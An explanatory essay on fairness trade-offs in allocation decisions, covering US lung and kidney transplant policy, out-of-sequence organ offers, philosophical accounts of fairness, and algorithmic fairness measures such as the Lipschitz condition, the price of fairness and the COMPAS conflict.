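The United States has tried replacing sharp cutoffs with a finer measure for patients who need lung transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which hospitals must offer donated organs to patients. There are never enough lungs. In 2024, 3,710 candidates joined the waiting list and surgeons transplanted only 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

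Until 2023, as *Identical versus compatible blood typing* describes, a computer first grouped lung transplant candidates by whether they had the donor's blood type and were within 250 miles of the donor hospital, then ranked the candidates in each group by a medical score. A patient just outside the circle could not rank ahead of one just inside it with the same blood type, however much sicker the patient outside was. OPTN (2019) proposed replacing these "hard boundaries" with a single score that combined all the factors. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) mentions a second aim, which was to make clear how much each factor counted.

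The new system started in March 2023. It calculated a score out of 100 for each candidate every time lungs became available, with these maximum points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year on the waiting list | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Blood type, height and antibodies that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Joined the waiting list before the age of 18 | 20 |
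| Previously donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 |

The first year's results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient waiting for one year. Removals from the list because of death or becoming too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years, and the most urgent patients had the shortest waits. The median distance between donor and transplant hospitals doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles. The figures compare one period with another, so the score may not have caused all of the improvement, but the results are what its designers hoped for.

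Patients gained on average, but those with blood type O did not. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can accept type O lungs as well as their own type. In the first months after the reform, type O candidates received transplants at a rate of only 218 per 100 patient-years. OPTN changed the blood-type points in September 2023, and the rate rose to 263, about what it had been before the reform. Replacing a sharp cutoff with a score doesn't ensure that the score's weights are right.

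A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access seems to have improved for women, short people and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. It also finds that patients are still at a disadvantage if they have blood type O, the most restrictive antibodies, or a hospital that is cautious about which lungs it accepts. Hospitals' caution is not part of the score.

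A review board can also make exceptions by awarding a candidate extra points. According to committee minutes from OPTN (2025), the vice chair was encouraged that the policy was meeting its goals, but candidates in one diagnosis group were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after the board had approved an exception. The score may measure urgency badly for that group, and if so, individual exceptions were not making up for its flaw.

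At least one sharp cutoff remained after the reform. A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets all the points for young candidates, and a patient who joins the day after gets none. Those points were a fifth of the maximum score, and the difference doesn't disappear the next day, as it does for someone who is one day too young for a driving licence. There may be good reasons to favour children, but they don't explain why the whole preference should end all at once at 18.

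Even with a continuous score, a tiny difference in points can decide who gets a transplant, because the lungs from one donor usually go to one patient. The new system does better over many offers because each donor is in a different place, which changes the ranking. A patient who narrowly misses one pair of lungs may come first for the next, so similar patients have similar chances over time, provided they live long enough to receive another offer.

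### When hospitals skip the list

The finer ranking turned out to be harder to follow. In October 2025, federal officials documented a rise in "allocation out of sequence", in which lungs go to someone other than the next patient on the list. The rise coincided with the new system. OPTN's board responded with an emergency change, effective May 2026, that raised the weight of distance from 10 to 15 percent and reduced every other weight by about one-eighteenth. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the change was meant to make the order easier to follow by cutting travel and the number of hospitals near the top of each list.

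The new formula doesn't bring back the old circle. A candidate at 251 nautical miles gets only 0.0025 of a point less than one at 249. Even between 50 and 100 miles, where the score falls fastest, each extra mile lowers the score by only 0.03 of a point. But distance now has more weight relative to urgency, so some patients who would have come first under the earlier weights no longer do.

The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* objects that the board overrode its own lung committee's unanimous opposition and did not hold the usual public consultation beforehand. Critics also cite early modelling that suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, an organisation of transplant coordinators supports the change, arguing that shorter journeys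 make lungs less likely to go to waste. Vanderbilt Transplant Center replies that out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen without the change, because hospitals knew that officials were watching them.

Vanderbilt's point matters because the emergency change gives the sickest patients somewhat less priority in order to get hospitals to follow the list. That loss is unnecessary if enforcement alone can get hospitals to comply. Otherwise, the earlier score was less fair in practice than it appeared, since a high place on the list does little for a patient whom hospitals pass over. OPTN expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but not end it, and plans to track deaths on the waiting list by urgency, blood type and region. The emergency rule will expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it.

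## Trading fairness against other goods

When the US transplant network gave distance more weight in its lung score, it gave the sickest patients slightly less priority in exchange for a list that hospitals might follow. Many departures from individual fairness are similar trades. The decision-maker knows what fairness requires and could do it, but would have to give up something else, such as lives, accuracy or money. Whether the trade can be right depends on what kind of value fairness is, and on how much of the other good the decision-maker would have to give up for a given amount of fairness.

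### Claims and their weight

In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome treats fairness as one value among several. He distinguishes claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. People have a claim to a good when someone owes it to them, not merely when things would go better if they had it. Fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. People with stronger claims should get more, but those with weaker claims should still get something.

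Some goods can't be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would treat them equally but leave both claims completely unmet. Broome proposes a lottery, because a real chance of the kidney partly satisfies a patient's claim to it. Where claims differ in strength, the same reasoning favours unequal chances. Suppose each person's claim is scored from 0 to 1 by its strength, the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, and each person's chance equals their score. The gap between two people's chances then equals the distance between them, so the lottery just meets the Lipschitz condition. It still does if scarcity makes the organisers cut every chance by the same proportion.

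Broome also holds that other reasons can outweigh fairness. In his example, one of several people has to go on a mission and will probably die. The people are alike except that one has talents that would help the mission succeed but wouldn't help her survive. Everyone has the same claim to stay behind, so the fair way to choose is by lottery. Her talents are a reason to send her, but they don't weaken her claim. If the mission matters enough, sending her may be right overall, though still unfair to her.

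This view explains how the health office that gave out vaccine in alphabetical order could have been right to do so and still owe Young an explanation. It doesn't settle how much weight fairness should get, and a decision-maker who sets that weight after seeing the benefits can justify almost any departure from fairness.

### Putting fairness first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls ranked his principles of justice so that nobody could trade them off in this way. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then a principle about inequalities of income and wealth. He called the ordering lexical because it works like a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. Under this ordering, a society may not give up fair opportunity for any amount of extra wealth, and it may pursue efficiency only within the limits of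 the principles.

Dwork and colleagues gave the Lipschitz condition the same kind of priority over their vendor's losses, so no amount of profit can justify departing from it.

Giving fairness strict priority protects people from a decision-maker who would always judge the benefits large enough to justify unfairness. But it is too demanding as a general rule for individual fairness. The health office would have to hold its three-day lottery however many people died in the meantime, and a bank would have to spend without limit to remove a gap of 0.001 between two applicants' chances. Rawls did not propose such a rule. His principles apply to a society's main institutions under reasonably favourable conditions, and he accepted that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, though it may be a good approximation in special cases.

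Frances Kamm defends a position in between. In an example from *Morality, Mortality* (1993), a rescuer can either save one person or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. If fairness had a fixed weight, curing enough sore throats would justify denying the first person an equal chance of rescue. Kamm thinks benefits this small are irrelevant when lives are at stake. Her view correctly implies that a bank shouldn't unfairly refuse someone a mortgage to save each of a million customers a penny. But it can't be the whole truth, since we accept some deaths for many people's convenience whenever we set a speed limit above walking pace.

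### What fairness costs

Anyone who accepts some trades needs to know the terms. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined the price as the share of the total benefit that people lose when they impose a fairness requirement:

price of fairness = (T − F) / T,

where T is the largest total benefit possible without the requirement and F is the largest total possible with it. Take the college that gains one unit by admitting its first applicant and loses one by admitting its second. It can expect to gain 1 without the Lipschitz condition, but only 0.3 with it if the two applicants are 0.3 apart, so the price is 70 percent.

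Bertsimas and his co-authors also calculated how much total benefit can be lost to fairness. One rule they studied makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. If everyone's largest possible benefit is the same, this rule reduces the total by at most 11 percent for two people and 67 percent for ten.

In *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints*, Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues (2026) study what must be given up for fairness in matching, such as assigning students to schools. If well-off families live near the elite schools, sending students to nearby schools segregates them. A city that wants 60 percent of its poorer students in elite schools therefore has to accept longer journeys. Because meeting such a target exactly can require longer journeys than a city would accept, Bleistein and colleagues also developed looser methods, one of which adds a penalty for missing the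 target.

How much is lost by being fair depends on whose benefits we count. A lender that overcharges borrowers who can't shop around loses profit when it stops, but nobody should weigh that loss against fairness. Accuracy raises a similar problem. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of predicting students' grades and points out that the grades themselves reflect bias. A predictor that stops reproducing the bias will match those grades less well, so it will score as less accurate on the usual measures. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (Lee, Floridi and Singh, 2020) argues that fairness is closely connected to welfare and autonomy, and proposes a set of ethical indicators to give a fuller picture than a fairness measure alone.

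If an organisation plots the best result it could achieve at each level of unfairness, the points form a frontier. It has to choose between fairness and a better result only when it is on the frontier. Otherwise it can become fairer without giving anything up, so it can't use a trade-off as its excuse.

### Does the last bit of fairness cost most?

People often defend a small tolerance by saying that the last bit of fairness requires the largest sacrifice of other goods. If that is true, an organisation can avoid a large loss by stopping just short of the exact condition.

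Suppose a college wants to give one applicant a chance of 1 and another a chance of 0, but the metric puts them only 0.1 apart. With a tolerance of ε, their chances may differ by 0.1 + ε. If the college's loss is linear, meaning proportional to the distance between each chance and the one it wanted, the average loss over the two applicants is (0.9 − ε)/2. If the loss is the square of that distance, the college does best to move both chances equally, and the average loss is ((0.9 − ε)/2)².

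| Tolerance | Average linear loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0506 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With squared loss, a tolerance of 0.1 removes 21 percent of the extra loss caused by exact fairness, although removing all of it would take a tolerance of 0.9. A tolerance of 0.45 removes 75 percent. With linear loss, each unit of tolerance removes the same amount, so the argument for stopping just short of exact fairness fails.

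Generali Lince and colleagues proved a similar squared relationship for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to another group, with the same underlying ability. The fair predictor ranks a student among people of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions for that rank across the groups. The best way to keep a share α of the original unfairness is to mix the most accurate predictor with the fair one, giving the accurate one a weight of √α. The mixture loses (1 − √α)² as much accuracy as the fair predictor does.

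Removing the first three quarters of the unfairness therefore causes only 25 percent of the loss that comes from removing all of it, and removing the last quarter causes the other 75 percent. The last hundredth alone accounts for 19 percent. These figures depend on measuring unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' predictions, so keeping a quarter of the unfairness leaves half of the distance.

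The right loss function depends on the organisation's goal. Linear loss suits a college that measures success by how many of its students graduate, because each percentage point it takes from a promising applicant's chance of admission lowers the expected number of graduates by the same amount. Squared error is more suitable where one large mistake does more harm than several small ones, as in choosing a drug dose.

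With linear loss, the last step towards exact fairness can add more loss than earlier steps of the same size, but never less. This is because an organisation can always use the exactly fair procedure for a random share of its decisions and its preferred procedure for the others, which achieves that share of the fairness for the same share of the added loss. The last step can add more loss than earlier ones when more people are involved. Suppose the college has a second pair of applicants, 0.6 apart and not at all similar to the first pair, whom it would also like at 1 and 0. Up to a tolerance of 0.4, each extra unit of tolerance reduces the loss on both pairs. Above 0.4, the second pair no longer conflicts with the fairness condition, so each extra unit reduces the loss only on the first pair and saves half as much.

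This reasoning works only if the college can randomise. If it must give every applicant a definite yes or no, the original two applicants have to get the same answer at any tolerance below 0.9. At 0.9, the college can accept one and reject the other.

The shape of the frontier also determines whether a compromise makes sense. Suppose the college adds w times the tolerance to its average loss and minimizes the total. With linear loss, it should be exactly fair if w is above 0.5 and ignore fairness if w is below 0.5. With squared loss and a w of 0.2, it should choose a tolerance of 0.5. Someone who weighs fairness against other goods, as Broome does, may therefore end up at either extreme, and a small change in the weight can move them from one to the other.

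How an organisation measures the tolerance affects the price as well. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, worked out the best way to bring two groups' predictions closer together under three measures of the gap, using squared error. Suppose the groups are equally large, and people at the same rank in each group get predictions 2 points apart in the lower half and 10 points apart in the upper half. Their formulas give these results for a tolerance of 4 points:

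| What the 4-point tolerance limits | Gap left in lower half | Gap left in upper half | Price (increase in squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 1.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Largest gap | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

Removing the gaps completely would mean giving up 13. A limit on the average requires the smallest sacrifice because it leaves most of the largest gap in place. If an organisation says it allows "a tolerance of 4 points" without saying what the points measure, nobody can tell how much fairness it will achieve.

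### Kinds of fairness that conflict

Sometimes one kind of fairness competes with another. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS risk tool had labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant the same for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. The two findings are compatible.

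Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who won't. It therefore flags 40 + 10 = 50 people in group A and 24 + 14 = 38 in group B, even though its error rates are the same for both groups. The flagged people in group A are also more likely to reoffend: 80 percent of them will, compared with 63 percent in group B.

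The conflict comes from the base rates. A group's flagging rate is its base rate times the share of reoffenders flagged, plus the rest of the group times the share of non-reoffenders flagged. If those two shares are the same in both groups, the difference in flagging rates must be

(difference in base rates) × (share of reoffenders flagged − share of non-reoffenders flagged),

which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To bring it to zero while base rates differ, the tool would have to flag reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, and it would then be useless. Similar proofs show that a tool can't have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same in each group unless it predicts perfectly.

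Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extended this to approximate fairness. They call the bracketed difference, 0.6 in the example, the predictive signal. They add the gap in flagging rates to the larger of the gaps in the two error rates, and prove that

predictive signal ≤ (total of the gaps) / (difference in base rates).

A tool with a signal of 0.6 must therefore have gaps totalling at least 0.12 when the base rates differ by 0.2, but the minimum may be only 0.012 when they differ by 0.02. The imaginary tool is on this limit. A court could halve its 0.12 gap by ignoring the tool in a randomly chosen half of cases and flagging nobody in them, but this would also halve the signal to 0.3. This part of the frontier is a straight line, so again each equal reduction in the gap loses the same amount of signal. Beyond a certain signal, a tool can improve only by letting error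 rates differ between groups, and the frontier bends.

The theorem in Matsui Smola and Smola's title is that no finite list of such criteria can certify a system as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, some further criterion will reveal a difference. However, they count a difference in the average of almost any function of the data as a violation, and many such differences are not unfair to anyone. They rightly conclude that designers should choose criteria deliberately for the people a system affects, because meeting one criterion may prevent the system from meeting another.

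### How large the trade-offs are in practice

These proofs show that trade-offs exist, but not that they are large. In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were negligible in several public policy projects covering education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each project, an agency could help only a limited number of people. Adjusting how many people the agency selected from each group made people in need about equally likely to get help whatever their group, with almost no loss of accuracy.

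Later results vary more. Generali Lince and colleagues predicted first-year grades using records of more than 21,000 American law students. Removing 99 percent of the measured unfairness between black and white students of similar ability raised the prediction error by 5 percent. When they estimated ability by another method, removing 80 percent raised the error by only 0.2 percent. Exact fairness multiplied the error by about 100 in artificial data they created, where outcomes were almost perfectly predictable and ability had opposite effects in the two groups.

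Matsui Smola and Smola computed the frontier for COMPAS and two income data sets, and found that most established methods for producing fair data fell well short of it, so users of those methods could often have had more accuracy without any loss of fairness. They also split each data set at random ten times and tested the effect of equalizing error rates between groups. In all 30 cases, this made predictions worse for the group that was easier to predict and no better for the other group.

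Individual fairness can reduce accuracy by more than these figures indicate. Salganik and colleagues' full method, for example, lowered the accuracy score on their network of academic authors by about 15 percent. The studies measure fairness and accuracy in different ways, so nobody can combine their results into a typical loss. The reported losses range from almost nothing to almost everything, so an organisation that blames a trade-off for its unfairness should be able to produce its own figures.

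### Kidneys offered out of order

The rise in out-of-order lung offers was part of a wider increase. About one in 45 transplanted organs in the US went out of list order in 2018, and nearly one in five in 2024 (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026, *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*). Kidneys are the best-studied case.

About 90,000 people in the US are waiting for a kidney. For each donated kidney, a computer ranks the candidates, mainly by how long they have waited. One of 56 regional organ procurement organisations then offers the kidney to their hospitals in that order. Hospitals often decline, and the kidney deteriorates in cold storage. A procurement organisation that fears losing the kidney may stop working down the list and offer it to a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can choose any of its own patients, and the skipped hospitals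 may never learn that a kidney was available for their patients.

AOPO, the association of organ procurement organisations, calls this a "rescue pathway" and defends it as a way to prevent waste. *Fixing a Mismatch* likewise argues that proper use of out-of-order offers saves organs, shortens waiting times and makes moral sense. Even on Kamm's view, saving organs is a serious enough good to compete with fairness, since a kidney can save a life. In the year to October 2024, about 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from adult donors went unused.

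Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the diverted kidneys would otherwise have gone to waste. Suppose a procurement organisation diverts 100 kidneys. If 50 would have gone to waste, it saves those 50 and takes the other 50 from people with stronger claims. If only 2 would have gone to waste, it saves 2 and takes 98 from people with stronger claims.

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found that the practice had spread far beyond emergencies. The number of kidneys transplanted out of order rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. Procurement organisations typically reached the 466th place on the list before skipping anyone in 2020, but only the 29th in 2024.

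To find out whether poor quality explained this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney transplanted in order and the other out of order. The kidney allocated in order typically went to someone ninth on the list, and the other to someone 462nd. The out-of-order kidney spent almost five hours longer in cold storage and travelled farther. An organisation worried about waste might be expected to offer it to the hospital that had accepted the first kidney, but even in 2024 only 15 percent went there. Survival did not differ significantly between the two groups of patients.

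This is strong evidence that many of these donors' kidneys were acceptable, but doesn't prove hospitals would have taken the second kidney in order. One kidney may have an injury or an awkward blood vessel that the national data don't record. Of the kidneys transplanted out of order, 58 percent were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant.

Yu and colleagues describe the people who received the kidneys, so the effect on those passed over, who had stronger claims under the list's own rules, is less certain. Compared with patients who received the matching kidney in order, out-of-order recipients were more likely to be white or Asian, be male, have a degree and have private insurance. Black patients received 40 percent of the in-order kidneys but only 32 percent of the out-of-order kidneys. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, the typical time on it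 was 4.7 years for the in-order group and 2.7 years for the out-of-order group. The departures therefore seem to have favoured people who were already better off in other ways.

The evidence that the practice reduced waste is poor. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, points out in *Staying Compliant* that waste rose as out-of-order offers increased, and that organisations which made more of these offers tended to waste more organs. Neither fact settles whether the offers helped, because organisations with older or more damaged kidneys would probably make more out-of-order offers and waste more organs even if they did. A study quoted by Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, provides stronger evidence, because it compared changes within procurement organisations between 2020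 and 2023. It found no link between a rise in out-of-order offers and a change in waste.

He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the following year. The share of kidneys transplanted out of order fell from 20.2 to 16.8 percent, while the share of recovered kidneys that hospitals used rose from 69.7 to 72.0 percent. Officials had changed how they scored kidney quality and had begun to enforce the list more strictly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of following the list. But it counts against the prediction that fewer out-of-order offers would noticeably increase waste.

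The defence is also weaker for better kidneys. In the first of those years, hospitals used about 97 percent of the kidneys in the best quality category, yet 8 percent of the transplants in that category were out of order. Few of those kidneys were probably at risk of being wasted. In the worst category, hospitals used only 30 percent. The out-of-order share there did not fall in the second year, and some of the out-of-order offers may well have saved a kidney from being wasted.

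The official response has become stricter. In a letter, the transplant network defended testing short-term exceptions to the usual order (OPTN, 2024). HRSA (2025) then ordered the network to produce a plan for dealing with out-of-order offers. The patient group DPC (2025) asked the agency to investigate whether the practice reduced waste. Federal rules let a hospital give an organ to another suitable patient if the intended recipient can't use it and it would otherwise go to waste. But the government's position, set out in OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, is that this exception applies only to hospitals and doesn't authorise procurement organisations to skip the list.

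In July 2025, Lynch, who heads HRSA's organ transplant branch, told the network that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". The network had paused its members' individual exceptions, and he asked it not to create new fast-track rules until it could show how they would work while the existing ones were widely disregarded. In August, officials told procurement organisations to follow the list and launched a public dashboard. It showed that 15.2 percent of organ allocations in June were out of order, compared with 19 percent of transplants in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The agency later replaced monthly reviews of individual cases with the dashboard and compliance reports because the reviews had not led to meaningful action, according to HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*.

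HRSA's reasons for a threshold of zero are closer to Broome's than to Rawls's, although the threshold itself resembles Rawls's strict priority. Lynch calls reducing waste a top priority and asks officials to watch for any lasting increase in it. He supports following the list partly because the data do not show that doing so wastes more kidneys. If they did, he would have to say how many more wasted kidneys he would accept to keep to the list's order.

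A ban on all exceptions is a reasonable response to discretion that favoured the well-insured and produced no measurable benefit. It is harder to defend for the worst kidneys, which are the most likely to be wasted if placement is delayed. *Fixing a Mismatch* suggests making it part of the official order to offer older kidneys first to older patients who live nearby. Hospitals could then place these kidneys quickly without skipping anyone on the list, and patients could see the rule and argue about it before they missed out on a kidney because of it.

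## Departures for group equality and past injustice

The kidneys that American organisations offered out of order went disproportionately to patients who were already better off. Some decision-makers instead depart from individual fairness to make groups' results more equal or to repair a past wrong. A college might favour an applicant from a disadvantaged group over one from another group with the same test score, or a bank might accept lower credit scores from a minority it once refused to serve. Such a policy is easiest to defend if the scores were misleading. If they were accurate, its defenders have to explain why equality between groups outweighs the complaint of the person passed over.

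### When individual fairness brings parity with it

Sometimes no departure is necessary, because treating similar people similarly already gives two groups nearly equal results. Dwork and colleagues worked out when the Lipschitz condition guarantees this. Their answer depends on the earthmover distance, which measures how far apart two groups are. Imagine each group as a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread out according to where its members stand on the similarity metric. The earthmover distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other:

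d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the share of earth that moves from person x in group S to person y in group T.

Dwork and colleagues proved that this distance equals the largest gap between the groups' average chances that any procedure satisfying the condition can produce. The proof assumes that no distance exceeds 1 and that a direct distance is never longer than a detour through a third person. A pairing argument shows why the gap can't be larger. If the groups are the same size, each member of S can be paired with a different member of T. The condition limits the gap within each pair to the distance between the two people, so the gap between the groups can't exceed the average distance within pairs. This is true of every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. For example, if each member of S can be paired with a different member of T only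 0.05 away, the groups' average chances can't differ by more than 0.05.

In the loan example that Dwork and colleagues use, the groups are much further apart. Group S has 100 members, 90 of them with low credit scores, and group T has 900 members, also with 90 low scorers. The metric sets the distance between two people at 0 if they are in the same score class and at 1 if they are not. To match the mix of scores in T, 80 percent of S would have to move from low to high, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. If a lender shows its better loan offer only to high scorers, 10 percent of S and 90 percent of T see it, a gap of 0.8, which is the largest the theorem allows.

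The lender has treated similar people similarly, and a better offer for people more likely to repay may seem fair. But Dwork and colleagues point out that a lender that dislikes group S could satisfy the same condition while sending low scorers a hostile message, instead of the ordinary offer, to drive them away. It would lose 90 percent of S and only 10 percent of T.

If the lender also had to reach parity, it would have to ignore credit scores, just as the risk tool would have had to flag reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often. A looser version of parity doesn't help much. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes an American rule of thumb for hiring that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. A lender that followed this rule and showed the better offer to every high scorer would also have to show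 it to at least 76 percent of low scorers.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed "fair affirmative action", a method that reaches parity while still using the scores. It keeps the Lipschitz condition within S and within T but relaxes it between members of S and members of T.

The method first gives each member of S one or more counterparts in T, each with a probability. Together these assignments must cover T evenly. Similar members of S must get similar assignments, and the total distance between people and their counterparts must be as small as possible. In the loan example, the ten high scorers in S get high-scoring counterparts. The 90 low scorers in S are at distance 0 from one another, so each gets an 8/9 chance of a high-scoring counterpart and a 1/9 chance of a low-scoring one.

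The lender then chooses its preferred treatment of T under the Lipschitz condition, and each member of S gets the treatment of a randomly drawn counterpart. If the lender treats T as before, low scorers in S have an 8/9 chance of seeing the better offer, while low scorers in T have no chance. On average, 80 low scorers and 10 high scorers in S see it, or 90 percent of the group, the same share as in T.

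| | People | Chance under scores alone | Chance under fair affirmative action | Chance if there are only 820 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers in S | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Low scorers in S | 90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| High scorers in T | 810 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Low scorers in T | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better offers shown | | 820 | 900 | 820 |

Only the 8,100 pairs made up of a low scorer from each group violate the condition. Each pair has a gap of 8/9 at distance 0. Dwork and colleagues also proved that the largest violation between each member of S and anyone in T, averaged over S, can't exceed the smallest average distance to the counterparts. In the example, both quantities are 0.8.

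If the lender can make as many better offers as it likes, nobody in T loses one, and the lender takes on the risk of 80 more low scorers. If it can make only 820, the last column applies. About 73 low scorers in S then see a better offer, and about 72 high scorers in T who would have seen one under the old rule do not.

The method also lets the lender consider its losses on S when it decides how to treat T, which can cost members of T the better offer. Suppose the lender gains one unit from each high scorer who sees the better offer and loses c units from each low scorer who does. With unlimited offers, its total is 820 − 80c. If c exceeds 10.25, the lender does best to withdraw the better offer from everyone. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow a version that ignores the lender's losses on S, which they think might suit a lender that knows little about S or has a special legal status because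 of past discrimination.

A simpler policy would require parity and apply the condition only within each group, without requiring close counterparts. A hostile lender, like the firm that left out the strongest minority candidates, could then show the better offer to the 90 low scorers in S and hide it from the 10 high scorers. This would meet parity exactly and satisfy the condition within each group. Fair affirmative action prevents this by keeping the distance to counterparts as small as possible.

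### Correcting the metric instead

The lender could justify the same offers by arguing that the scores are wrong. Suppose it places everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, with low scorers in T at 0 and high scorers in both groups at 1. It places low scorers in S at 8/9 because it concludes that they have much more potential than their scores suggest. Under fair affirmative action, each person's chance then equals their position. If distance is the difference between two people's positions, the offers satisfy the condition for every pair and don't depart from individual fairness after all. The earthmover distance between the groups also falls, from 0.8 to about 0.18.

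Dwork and colleagues also mention this route. They connect it with a common argument for affirmative action, that existing measures miss potential people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the strongest members of S resemble the strongest members of T, even if those in S have lower scores.

A correction, if accurate, is a better defence than a relaxed condition, because the low scorer in T then has no equally qualified rival who got a better outcome. But it needs evidence, and a lender that says the scores understate how reliably members of S repay can check its records. If low scorers in S default as often as low scorers in T, the claim is false. A claim about undeveloped potential is harder to test, because someone with great potential may still default.

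Dwork and colleagues suggest looking for a metric that gives the two groups a small earthmover distance while staying as close as possible to the original metric. This calculation is sensible if there is already good reason to think the groups are equal, but it is not itself evidence that they are.

### Whether the two ideals conflict

Binns argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, because the choice of measure depends on what someone thinks caused the differences between groups. Someone who attributes them to personal choices can use an unadjusted similarity metric, or a group criterion that requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If they blame unjust social structures instead, they can use an adjusted metric or statistical parity. The familiar conflict comes from combining an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, since the two reflect opposite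 views of the cause.

Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women have repaid loans less reliably than men, partly because clerks were more lenient when men paid late and partly because more women are single parents, whose expenses are hard to predict. If the bank decides that neither fact should count against women, it can adjust women's records or aim for parity. Either way, a man may lose a loan to a woman with a worse record. Binns thinks the man can't call this unfair unless he disputes the bank's view of what caused the difference.

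*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) treats the conflict as mathematical and unavoidable except in trivial cases. If a model's predictions differ between two groups, any adjustment that makes them equal without giving everyone the same result must, for some predictions, give members of different groups different results. Two people who differ only in group are then treated differently. This argument is correct if the metric ignores group membership, but Binns's adjusted metric takes membership into account, so the argument does not refute his claim.

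In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) discuss the same tension as a criticism of group fairness, which they call "latent affirmative action". Using a different threshold for each group gives different results to defendants with the same risk score. They allow that this may be acceptable if the data behind the scores are biased, or if the aim is to balance access to education or jobs.

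Binns's reconciliation works better for groups than for individuals. His imaginary college adds 100 points to one group's test scores to allow for adversity. An applicant from that group who had private tutors gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights to support a family, while an applicant from the other group who also worked nights gets none. These applicants can agree with the college's view of society and still complain that it has treated similar people differently.

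Researchers have little evidence of how large the conflict is in practice. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found only 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness in detail, including Binns's philosophical paper. Most of the methods had been tested on the same few data sets, mainly American incomes, COMPAS and German credit records, and only nine works had public code. Some studies found that improving group fairness made individual fairness worse, while others found settings in which both improved. One group of researchers argues that some trade-offs come from biased data rather than from mathematics. The review gives no typical figure for the size of the conflict, and the measures are probably too varied to support one. But once an organisation has chosen a metric, it can calculate the earthmover distance for its own applicants.

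### When parity is morally justified

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi distinguish two of the causes that Binns's bank considered. Measurement bias makes people's records differ from their real abilities, as when clerks overlook men's late payments. "Life's bias" makes people's abilities differ from what they could have been, for instance because one group can't afford unpaid internships. Correcting measurement bias seems right because nobody is responsible for other people's mistakes about them. But nobody is responsible for the circumstances of their birth either, so the same argument seems to support correcting life's bias, at least when it is unjust.

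This suggests that a decision-maker should use statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias has made them look unequal or unjust life's bias has made them unequal. To apply this rule, people must agree about which influences are unjust, and they may not. Some philosophers think parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the children gain an advantage. Luck egalitarians object to any advantage that a person isn't responsible for having. The two sides could disagree about whether to use parity even if they agreed on every fact about the groups.

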